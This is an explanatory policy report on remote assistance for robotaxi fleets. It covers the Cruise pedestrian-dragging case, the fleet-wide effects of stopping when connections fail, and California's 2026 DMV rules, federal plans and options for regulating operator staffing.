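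Fortune (2024) reported that the car detected the woman and stopped, but wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and then began to pull over with her pinned beneath it. Pulling over would have been sensible after a minor side impact, because it clears the lane and moves the passengers away from traffic.

Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical cause. Exponent found that the system failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her and was wrong about the car's own position, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. These errors led the car to continue instead of making an emergency stop.

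California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the pullover "increased the risk of, and may have caused, further injury". Koopman, the safety engineer, says more firmly that the movement was meant to improve safety but caused serious further injury. He also notes that the car moved without waiting for remote help. An operator might have prevented the dragging, but only if the cameras showed where the woman was and the car stayed still while the operator looked.

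If the car had stayed in its lane after the collision, it would have blocked traffic but would not have dragged the woman. The case therefore supports nearly the opposite of the conclusion that stopping was the failure, although it is sometimes listed that way and Tandon and colleagues include it in their table of stopping incidents. After a collision with a person, or with something the car cannot identify, the car should stay still until someone has checked around and beneath it. If the connection is also down, someone at the scene has to make that check.

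This exception is hard to build because the car has to recognise when it applies. The Cruise car would not have followed a rule about pedestrians if it had classified the crash as a side impact. A more cautious rule would keep the car still after any impact it could not explain with high confidence, but cars would then block lanes more often after minor knocks. Waymo's cars need no confirmation before they pull over. Waymo said in its letter to Markey that it aims to get a collision alert to an operator in about 100 milliseconds, but the operator then needs time to look.

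The investigation has limits. Cruise and its owner, General Motors, commissioned it, and Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors but no regulators, and left engineering questions to Exponent. Its findings were still unflattering to Cruise. The company's leaders knew about the dragging by the next morning but did not point it out when they briefed regulators that day. They relied on a video to show it, but connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing the whole video. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permit on October 24. Many of Cruise's leaders lost their jobs, and the company cut 24% of its workforce, according to Koopman (2024).

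### Does stopping prove dependence?

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey treats stopping after a lost connection as a sign that vehicles rely on remote operators, while Motional's letter attributes it to caution and keeping track of the fleet. The two sides are describing different abilities. A car that drives to the kerb and parks without help has shown that it can drive safely for a minute or two, but not that it could carry passengers all day on its own.

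Suppose a car needs a person's help on average once every eight hours of driving, at random times. Without that help, it could finish about 97% of 15-minute trips, but it would have a 71% chance of getting stuck at some point during a ten-hour day of driving.

Markey's office is right that the service depends on people but, as Motional says, the stop doesn't prove that the company's cars would be unsafe without them.

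Stopping as a precaution also implies some dependence, since it makes sense only if remote staff are sometimes needed, whether for driving, for passengers or for dealing with the police. Motional could support its case by publishing how long its cars can typically drive before they need a person, which would be a better measure of dependence than the stopping rule.

### From one car to a fleet

A stopping rule that works well for a single car can work badly for a fleet. Suppose 800 robotaxis are driving in a city, and each one that loses its connection stops for ten minutes. One in ten of the stopped cars finds no free space and blocks a lane.

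If each of the 800 cars loses its connection once a day at a random time, the stops are spread over 24 hours. If one server failure cuts off all the cars, they stop at the same time. The total stopped time is 8,000 minutes in both cases. The last row of the table assumes a city of 6,000 street blocks and an ambulance route that covers 30 of them.

| | Separate failures, spread over a day | One failure for the whole fleet |
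|---|---|---|
| Cars stopped at a given moment | About 6 | 800 |
| Cars blocking a lane | Fewer than 1 on average | 80 |
| Chance that the ambulance route includes a blocked lane | 0.3% | 33% |

These inputs are illustrative. An ambulance can often get around a car on a wide street, so many of those blocked lanes would cause little delay. But robotaxis gather on busy streets that ambulances also use, so the risk there could be higher than if they were spread evenly. Koopman warns that dozens or hundreds of robotaxis waiting for help during a public emergency could block emergency responders.

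Finding space also gets harder when many cars look for it at once. At 7 metres per car, 800 cars would need 5.6 kilometres of free kerb within a few minutes. The one-in-ten figure would probably rise, because the first cars to stop would take the best places. Kröger and Brettin, whose analysis covers private cars, note that a road shoulder may not have enough room for several vehicles from one fleet.

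Restarting the cars can take longer than the failure that stopped them. Kröger and Brettin report that under ISO 23793-1, a person must be involved before a vehicle resumes driving from a minimal risk condition. If an operator needed one minute to restart each car, 20 operators would take 40 minutes to restart all 800, even if the server had been down for only 30 seconds. Clearing the 80 cars stopped in traffic lanes could take hours if each needed a visit from a field crew.

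### Possible remedies

**Staggered stopping** would give each car a different time limit for driving out of contact. If the limits ran evenly from 2 to 20 minutes, a five-minute failure would stop about 133 of the 800 cars instead of all of them. In a longer failure, about 44 cars a minute would look for a space, which leaves time for some parked vehicles to move away. The drawback is that some cars would drive out of contact for up to 20 minutes. Each car would have to store its limit in advance, since the server could not assign one after failing.

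Preselected stopping places would keep cars away from tram tracks, hospital entrances and narrow streets. The company would have to keep the list of places current, and a space that was free when surveyed may be full when a car needs it. If every car carried the same list, many would drive to the same car park. Giving nearby cars different first choices would reduce this problem, even without a working network. Several automated vehicles could also coordinate their stops, which Vu and colleagues call a "concerted" manoeuvre. To do this during a mobile network failure, the cars would need a direct link to each other.

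**Allowing cars to finish their trips** would let passengers get out where they planned to. If all 800 cars had 15 minutes left to drive and needed help once every eight hours, about 25 would need it before they arrived. At one request an hour, about 177 would. In either case, some of those cars might solve the problem on their own, but the rule suits cars that rarely need help. Its main drawback is that in a disaster, the company could not tell the cars to avoid a fire or clear an evacuation route. Empty cars have no passengers to deliver, so they could park first.

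Automatic restart would remove most of the backlog after a short failure. Safely parked cars could rejoin traffic when the connection returned, perhaps at intervals so that they did not all send requests at once. But a passenger might be stepping out, or a firefighter might be working beside the car. The company would need a reliable way to detect both, and automatic restart would conflict with ISO 23793-1, which requires human involvement.

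**Limits on where cars drive** would prevent some bad stops. Kröger and Brettin suggest that a car perhaps should not use a road, even one it can drive well, if its fallback there would leave it at unacceptable risk. For a robotaxi company, this could rule out some tunnels, narrow streets and motorways without a shoulder. Passengers would have longer routes, and some neighbourhoods might lose the service. The limits could also vary with fleet size, since a street with room for one stopped car may not have room for five.

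Even a company that combined several of these remedies would need a plan for cars that end up in the way. Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley have called for emergency planning that covers lost communications, overwhelmed remote assistants and overwhelmed retrieval crews together. They want local officials involved as well as developers, because city staff often have the least power over the fleets despite knowing the streets best.

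## What do laws and standards require?

California law now requires some of this emergency planning. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless vehicles, adopted new rules on April 28, 2026 that require companies to answer emergency services quickly and plan for a lost connection. The rules do not limit the number of vehicles per operator.

The rules have separate articles for testing and commercial deployment. The testing article, under which companies cannot charge the public for rides, sets out the duties concerning remote staff, emergency calls and connections. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators, describes much the same duties without limiting them to testing.

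### No fixed ratio in California

A company that uses remote assistance must describe to the DMV how it assigns requests and how it decides how many assistants need to be available at a given time. The requirement doesn't set a particular number.

An earlier draft came closer to a ratio because it would have required companies to assess and state the maximum number of vehicles that each remote driver or assistant could safely monitor, according to *California Wants Input on Autonomous Truck Regs* (Lockridge, 2024). The California DMV published that draft to collect comments before it began formal rulemaking. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains the changes made after April 2025 and lists none to this requirement, so the agency had probably dropped the maximum by then.

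The two versions of the rule suit different jobs. A maximum number of vehicles makes sense for people who monitor them. The final rule is about people who answer requests, and the number needed depends partly on how long a vehicle may wait for an answer.

However, the DMV did not specify how long a wait is acceptable. For the illustrative fleet of 1,000 vehicles, one company could use the queueing formula to justify 20 operators and an average wait of 6 seconds, while another could use it to justify 17 operators and a wait of nearly three minutes. Both would have described their method, but the DMV decides what counts as sufficient, according to Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington. It could therefore still reject the second application, and neither company could know in advance what wait it would accept.

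### Who may do the job

California treats remote drivers much more strictly than remote assistants.

| Requirement | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Individual permit from the DMV | Yes | No |
| Driving licence | Valid for the past three years and right for the vehicle | Valid |
| Driving record | At most one violation point, no at-fault injury crash, no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years | No requirement |
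| Training | Certified for each remote driving task | Certified for each type of request |
| Fatigue | Company must describe how it assesses and reduces it | No requirement |
| Working hours | Limited for heavy commercial vehicles | No limit |

The California DMV first proposed permits for remote assistants too, and the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency supported them. The DMV dropped the proposal after companies objected that assistants do not perform the dynamic driving task. It added that assistants may change jobs often, so individual permits would burden the industry.

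The school-bus case in Austin is an argument against treating assistants so differently, because one assistant's wrong answer led a car to pass the bus illegally. But a permit based on driving records might not have prevented this, since reading a camera image correctly is a different skill from driving without getting violation points. Certifying assistants for each type of request addresses the problem more directly, provided the company tests them on difficult images as well as on procedure.

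The definitions matter because of this difference in treatment. The marked-up text in the California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026) follows J3016. Tesla's direct control clearly fits its description of remote driving, but Waymo's tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder is harder to classify. If the DMV counted using the tool as driving, the agents who use it would need permits.

The 2024 draft also required remote staff to work in California, which SFCTA (2024) supported. The final qualifications do not include this requirement. The DMV told the California Assembly Transportation Committee that a foreign driving licence counts as valid, so companies can employ remote staff outside the United States. Waymo can therefore keep using its agents in the Philippines.

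Remote drivers of heavy commercial vehicles must follow the hours rules for truck drivers, which allow 11 hours of driving within a 14-hour shift. Remote drivers of robotaxis have no such limit, although California bars taxi drivers from driving more than 12 hours in a day without a six-hour break. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, but the truck drivers' limit does not cover them because they are remote assistants.

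The staff requirements cover escalation only as a training topic. Remote drivers and assistants must learn the company's escalation process, but the company doesn't have to set a deadline for handing over unresolved cases.

### Emergency calls, emergency zones and manual override

Most of the emergency duties come from AB 1777, a California law of 2024 that followed complaints from San Francisco's public safety officials. For vehicles under 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), the California DMV has required companies to certify the following since July 1, 2026, when they apply for a driverless testing permit, renew it or make major changes to it:

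- Emergency officials have a free, dedicated phone line whenever a vehicle is on a public road, and staff pick up within 30 seconds.
- Officials near a vehicle can talk to staff through a two-way voice device and reach someone within 30 seconds.
- Remote staff can immobilise the vehicle, let an official move it or move it as the official directs.
- The company directs its fleet to leave or avoid an emergency area within two minutes of receiving an official's message.

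Driverless trucks must have a similar phone line with the same 30-second limit.

The 30-second limit should end waits like the 53-minute call during the blackout, but it covers only the time until someone picks up. The person who answers must know the vehicle's situation but may be a dispatcher or customer support worker, since the DMV's definition of remote operations support includes both. The call may then have to go to a colleague who can move the car, and the rules set no deadline for that.

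A company may not need many people to meet the limit. Dispatchers called Waymo 31 times in about five hours during the blackout. If each call took five minutes, the Erlang C formula suggests that three people who did nothing else could answer about 99% of the calls within 30 seconds. The company would need more people if calls came in clusters or if callers stayed on the line until a car moved. Even so, the staffing cost is small for a fleet of hundreds of cars, as long as the company keeps these people free when requests from vehicles surge.

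The two-minute limit covers only the time the company has to send the instruction, not the time the cars need to follow it. A car at 20 mph travels about a kilometre in two minutes, so it could drive into a small emergency zone before the instruction arrived. A car stuck in the zone cannot leave while it waits for an operator.

The California DMV's summary of the regulation is stricter than the regulation itself. The press release *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) states that vehicles inside a zone must exit and no others may enter. An earlier version of the regulation also banned driverless vehicles from operating in the zone, but the DMV replaced the ban with a duty to direct the fleet because companies had complained that the proposal went further than AB 1777.

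Officials also have to ask to join the system. Once an official gives notice, the company has 30 business days to provide the information needed to send and receive messages, so a city that waits until a disaster to ask may not get access in time.

Manufacturers do not have to include a manual override system. If a vehicle has one, police and firefighters must be able to use it to stop or move the vehicle, and the company must train them. The California DMV had proposed broader duties but limited them to vehicles that already have such a system. It did so because AB 1777 did not require the broader duties, vehicle design is a federal matter, and some purpose-built vehicles have no manual controls. Some commenters also feared that people would misuse published override instructions.

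Those are reasonable objections to requiring a steering wheel, but without one, firefighters have fewer options. If a vehicle has no override and its connection is down, remote staff cannot move it either, so someone has to tow it or push it out of the way.

### Lost connections and stranded vehicles

The California DMV requires companies to continuously monitor each driverless test vehicle and its two-way link, using a redundant communications network. Companies must also describe the backups and onboard abilities the vehicle has if the link weakens or fails. The DMV does not define "redundant" here, so it is unclear whether two modems on the same carrier would be enough.

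The DMV sets no maximum latency and no time after which a vehicle must pull over. But a driverless vehicle must meet J3016's description of Level 4 or 5, so its ADS has to be able to reach a minimal risk condition without an operator. A company may stop the car after two seconds or let it finish the trip, as long as it describes the arrangement.

This flexibility is sensible because the best response depends on the road. Its weakness is that the DMV doesn't require companies to demonstrate the response they describe. A regulator could ask a company to disconnect a test vehicle in a tunnel, at roadworks and halfway across a junction, and then record where it stops.

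The company must describe who does what for vehicles that have already stopped. The California DMV had also proposed asking for response times and the number and location of recovery staff, but it removed those items after companies commented that such information is "dynamic" and varies with operational needs. The DMV can still request details about specific incidents.

Variation in the numbers is a weak reason to leave them out entirely, because a company could give its target response time and minimum crew on duty, which change much less often than a daily rota. The DMV adopted the final text four months after Waymo's staff had to retrieve about 60 cars in one evening.

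Companies must report what the DMV calls "vehicle immobilizations", when a driverless vehicle stops in an active traffic lane and cannot continue, so someone has to retrieve it or drive it, at the scene or remotely. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee, each report gives the number of minutes before a person drove the vehicle, what the company tried first, and whether the vehicle blocked an emergency crew or stopped on rail tracks. The company must also report whether several of its vehicles were immobilized at the same time. These reports cover both test and commercial vehicles.

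The definition excludes a car that waits half an hour for an answer and then drives away by itself. Of Waymo's 1,593 stoppage events during the blackout, at most about 63 would have counted as immobilisations. The new reports will therefore show how long recovery takes but little about whether a company has enough remote assistants.

The DMV could previously only suspend or revoke a permit, but it can now also restrict fleet size, area, hours or weather conditions. These restrictions suit staffing problems well because cutting the fleet immediately reduces requests to operators, while training new operators takes weeks.

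California's rules may still change. According to the blog Inside Global Tech, the Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, have promised legal action, and federal law might override design requirements such as the two-way voice device.

### Federal rules

At the federal level, NHTSA regulates the safety of vehicles and equipment, while states keep authority over matters such as licensing. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the U.S. Department of Transportation's 2026–2030 national strategy for automated vehicles, *America Leads* (2026), leaves this division unchanged. A remote operator's job involves both federal and state authority, because it depends on the vehicle's equipment and the person's qualifications.

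NHTSA is updating its technical guidance on automated vehicles for the first time since 2017. The new version will cover remote assistance, emergency responders and behaviour after a crash. Holland & Knight describe it as voluntary. Markey had urged the agency to investigate the industry's remote assistance practices. That would be a much stronger step than guidance, because the agency could collect the request rates and error records that companies refused to give him.

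A binding federal standard is further off. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) states that the agency has started work on performance requirements for automated driving systems. The agency also has a three-year, $5 million partnership with SAE Industry Technologies Consortia to develop a national standard, according to an earlier briefing by Holland & Knight (2026). The standard is meant to replace the current mix of state rules. If it covers only how the vehicle drives, it could leave out remote operator staffing.

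Vehicles that do not meet federal safety standards, such as those without conventional controls, need an exemption from NHTSA. The agency can attach conditions to an exemption and, under its new approach, update them as the service grows. In principle, it could require a company to show that its remote assistance can support a larger fleet, although NHTSA does not present these conditions as a way to regulate remote staff. A robotaxi that meets all the standards needs no exemption, so such a requirement would miss many vehicles.

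Federal crash reporting has a similar gap because it covers only certain crashes, so companies don't have to report under it when a robotaxi blocks an ambulance without hitting anything. NHTSA can also examine safety defects, as it did with Waymo's school-bus recall, though usually after something has gone wrong.

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration is working on how rules written for human truck drivers should apply to automated trucks, a step Heavy Duty Trucking calls "long-awaited". NHTSA also takes part in work on a United Nations regulation for automated driving systems.

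### The industry's own guide

The 2023 best-practice guide on remote assistance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group, is voluntary, but the consortium's work has some influence on California law. Companies that apply for a permit there must submit a description of their safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle does not pose an unreasonable risk. The description must cover 14 subjects, including responses to crashes, cybersecurity and the safety of first responders. The California DMV writes that these subjects reflect AVSC best practices.

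TÜV SÜD's 2025 audit is the main outside check on how a company follows the guide. Waymo says the auditors found its practice consistent with industry guidance, which supports its claim that agents don't drive the cars.

The audit is much weaker evidence that the service has enough staff or gives correct answers. Waymo reported the audit's conclusion in its letter to Markey, but not the number of sessions the auditors reviewed, the share of wrong answers or the longest waits. An audit can confirm that a company trains and certifies its agents as the guide recommends without testing what happens when hundreds of cars send requests within an hour. Waymo's agents fell behind during the blackout in December of the same year.

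A more informative audit would test both speed and accuracy. The auditors could send the agents recorded scenes with known correct answers, including school buses and unclear traffic lights, then repeat the test at several times the usual request rate. Waymo could publish the error rates and waiting times without revealing where its cars drive.

### How the requirements compare

The international standard ISO 23793-1 and BSI's British guidance go further than California on the fallback itself.

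| Question | California's testing rules | Announced federal plans | Standards and guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many vehicles per operator? | No number; the company explains how it decides | Voluntary guidance on remote assistance | J3016 defines the roles but sets no number |
| How fast must the company respond? | 30 seconds for emergency calls; two minutes to direct the fleet out of a zone | Voluntary guidance on emergency responders | ISO 23793-1 requires a person before a vehicle restarts |
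| What happens on a lost connection? | Redundant network; the company describes the vehicle's response | Not among the announced topics | J3016 and ISO 23793-1 leave the fallback to the ADS; BSI wants onboard ability even with a remote driver |

None of these sets a maximum time for answering a vehicle's own request for help. California's 30-second rule applies when a firefighter calls the company, but not when a robotaxi waiting for help is blocking a driver.

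### A ratio, a waiting time or a safety case?

**A fixed ratio** is the easiest rule to inspect, because an official can count the operators on duty and the vehicles in service in one visit, without access to confidential software. The ratio also requires a company to keep spare staff for bad days, beyond what ordinary demand would justify.

According to The AV Market Strategist, Chinese regulators long required about one operator for every three vehicles. Pony.ai and WeRide have reported far more vehicles per operator, so either the limit has loosened or the companies count something different.

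At one operator per three vehicles, the illustrative fleet of 1,000 would need about 333 operators, who would be busy 5% of the time, or 15% if requests tripled. This ratio protects very well against a surge, but at an illustrative $30 an hour, operators would cost $10 for each hour a vehicle is in service, compared with 60 cents at 50 vehicles per operator. Operators would also spend most of each shift waiting, which Cummings warns can make people less alert.

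A looser ratio costs less but may not protect anyone. With one operator per 40 vehicles, the same fleet would have 25 operators. It would still pass an inspection even if each vehicle sent three one-minute requests an hour, which would give the operators twice as much work as they could handle.

**A performance rule** would instead limit how long vehicles wait for an answer and how long they block traffic, which are the delays that matter to people on the street. It would also reward a company for improving its software, because cars that need less help require fewer operators. The limit on blocked time would cover field crews as well, which a ratio of remote operators leaves out.

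The period over which regulators measure performance matters a great deal. The illustrative fleet handles about 8.8 million requests a year if it runs around the clock. Suppose the rule required operators to answer 99% of requests within two minutes, measured over a year. Five hours of tripled demand would produce about 6,000 late answers, or 0.07% of the yearly total. The company would easily meet the target even though hundreds of its vehicles had stood in the street for half an hour. A separate limit for the worst hour would catch such a failure.

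Companies could also meet a waiting-time target in harmful ways. Operators might rush their answers, or engineers might program vehicles to request help less often in uncertain situations. The regulator would therefore need to check a sample of answers for accuracy and track how often vehicles make mistakes without requesting help. This takes more data and expertise than counting operators' desks, and the companies have resisted giving Senator Markey even basic figures on how often their vehicles request help.

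A safety case lets each company explain how many operators it needs, what happens in a power cut and when it would suspend service. A single number would miss the difference in risk between 20 shuttles on a campus and 800 taxis in a city. A safety case can also cover rare events before they happen, whereas waiting times show a problem only once vehicles have started to wait.

The quality of a safety case depends on the company's assumptions and on how closely the regulator examines them. Waymo says its confirmation checks at dark traffic lights worked well in smaller outages. A safety case based on that experience could have been honest and still wrong for a fleet of hundreds. SFCTA argued that the DMV should also set basic standards of acceptable safety performance and make companies state whether they can meet them. The DMV kept the more flexible approach and asks for a description of the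 evidence rather than all of it.

The rules are particularly weak on fleet growth. Under the testing article, a company must resubmit its safety case when it renews its permit, normally every two years, or when it makes certain major changes, such as adding a new operating area. The California DMV appears to treat adding vehicles as an administrative change, which doesn't require a new safety case. It also dropped a proposal that companies send an updated case within 10 business days of any material change. A fleet could therefore grow tenfold while the DMV relied on a safety case written for the smaller fleet.

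For fleets whose remote operators answer requests, a performance rule works best because it directly measures response delay and can apply to any software. The company also needs a safety case for events too rare to appear in ordinary data, and should update it whenever its fleet doubles. A fixed ratio of operators to vehicles is better suited to remote driving and continuous monitoring, where the workload depends directly on the number of vehicles.

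California could move towards such a rule without replacing its current one. Companies already have to explain how they decide how many assistants to put on duty. The DMV could ask them to include the longest wait they consider acceptable, then compare it with the actual waits in their busiest hour each month. If a company repeatedly exceeded its own limit, the DMV could reduce its fleet until its assistants could meet that limit.
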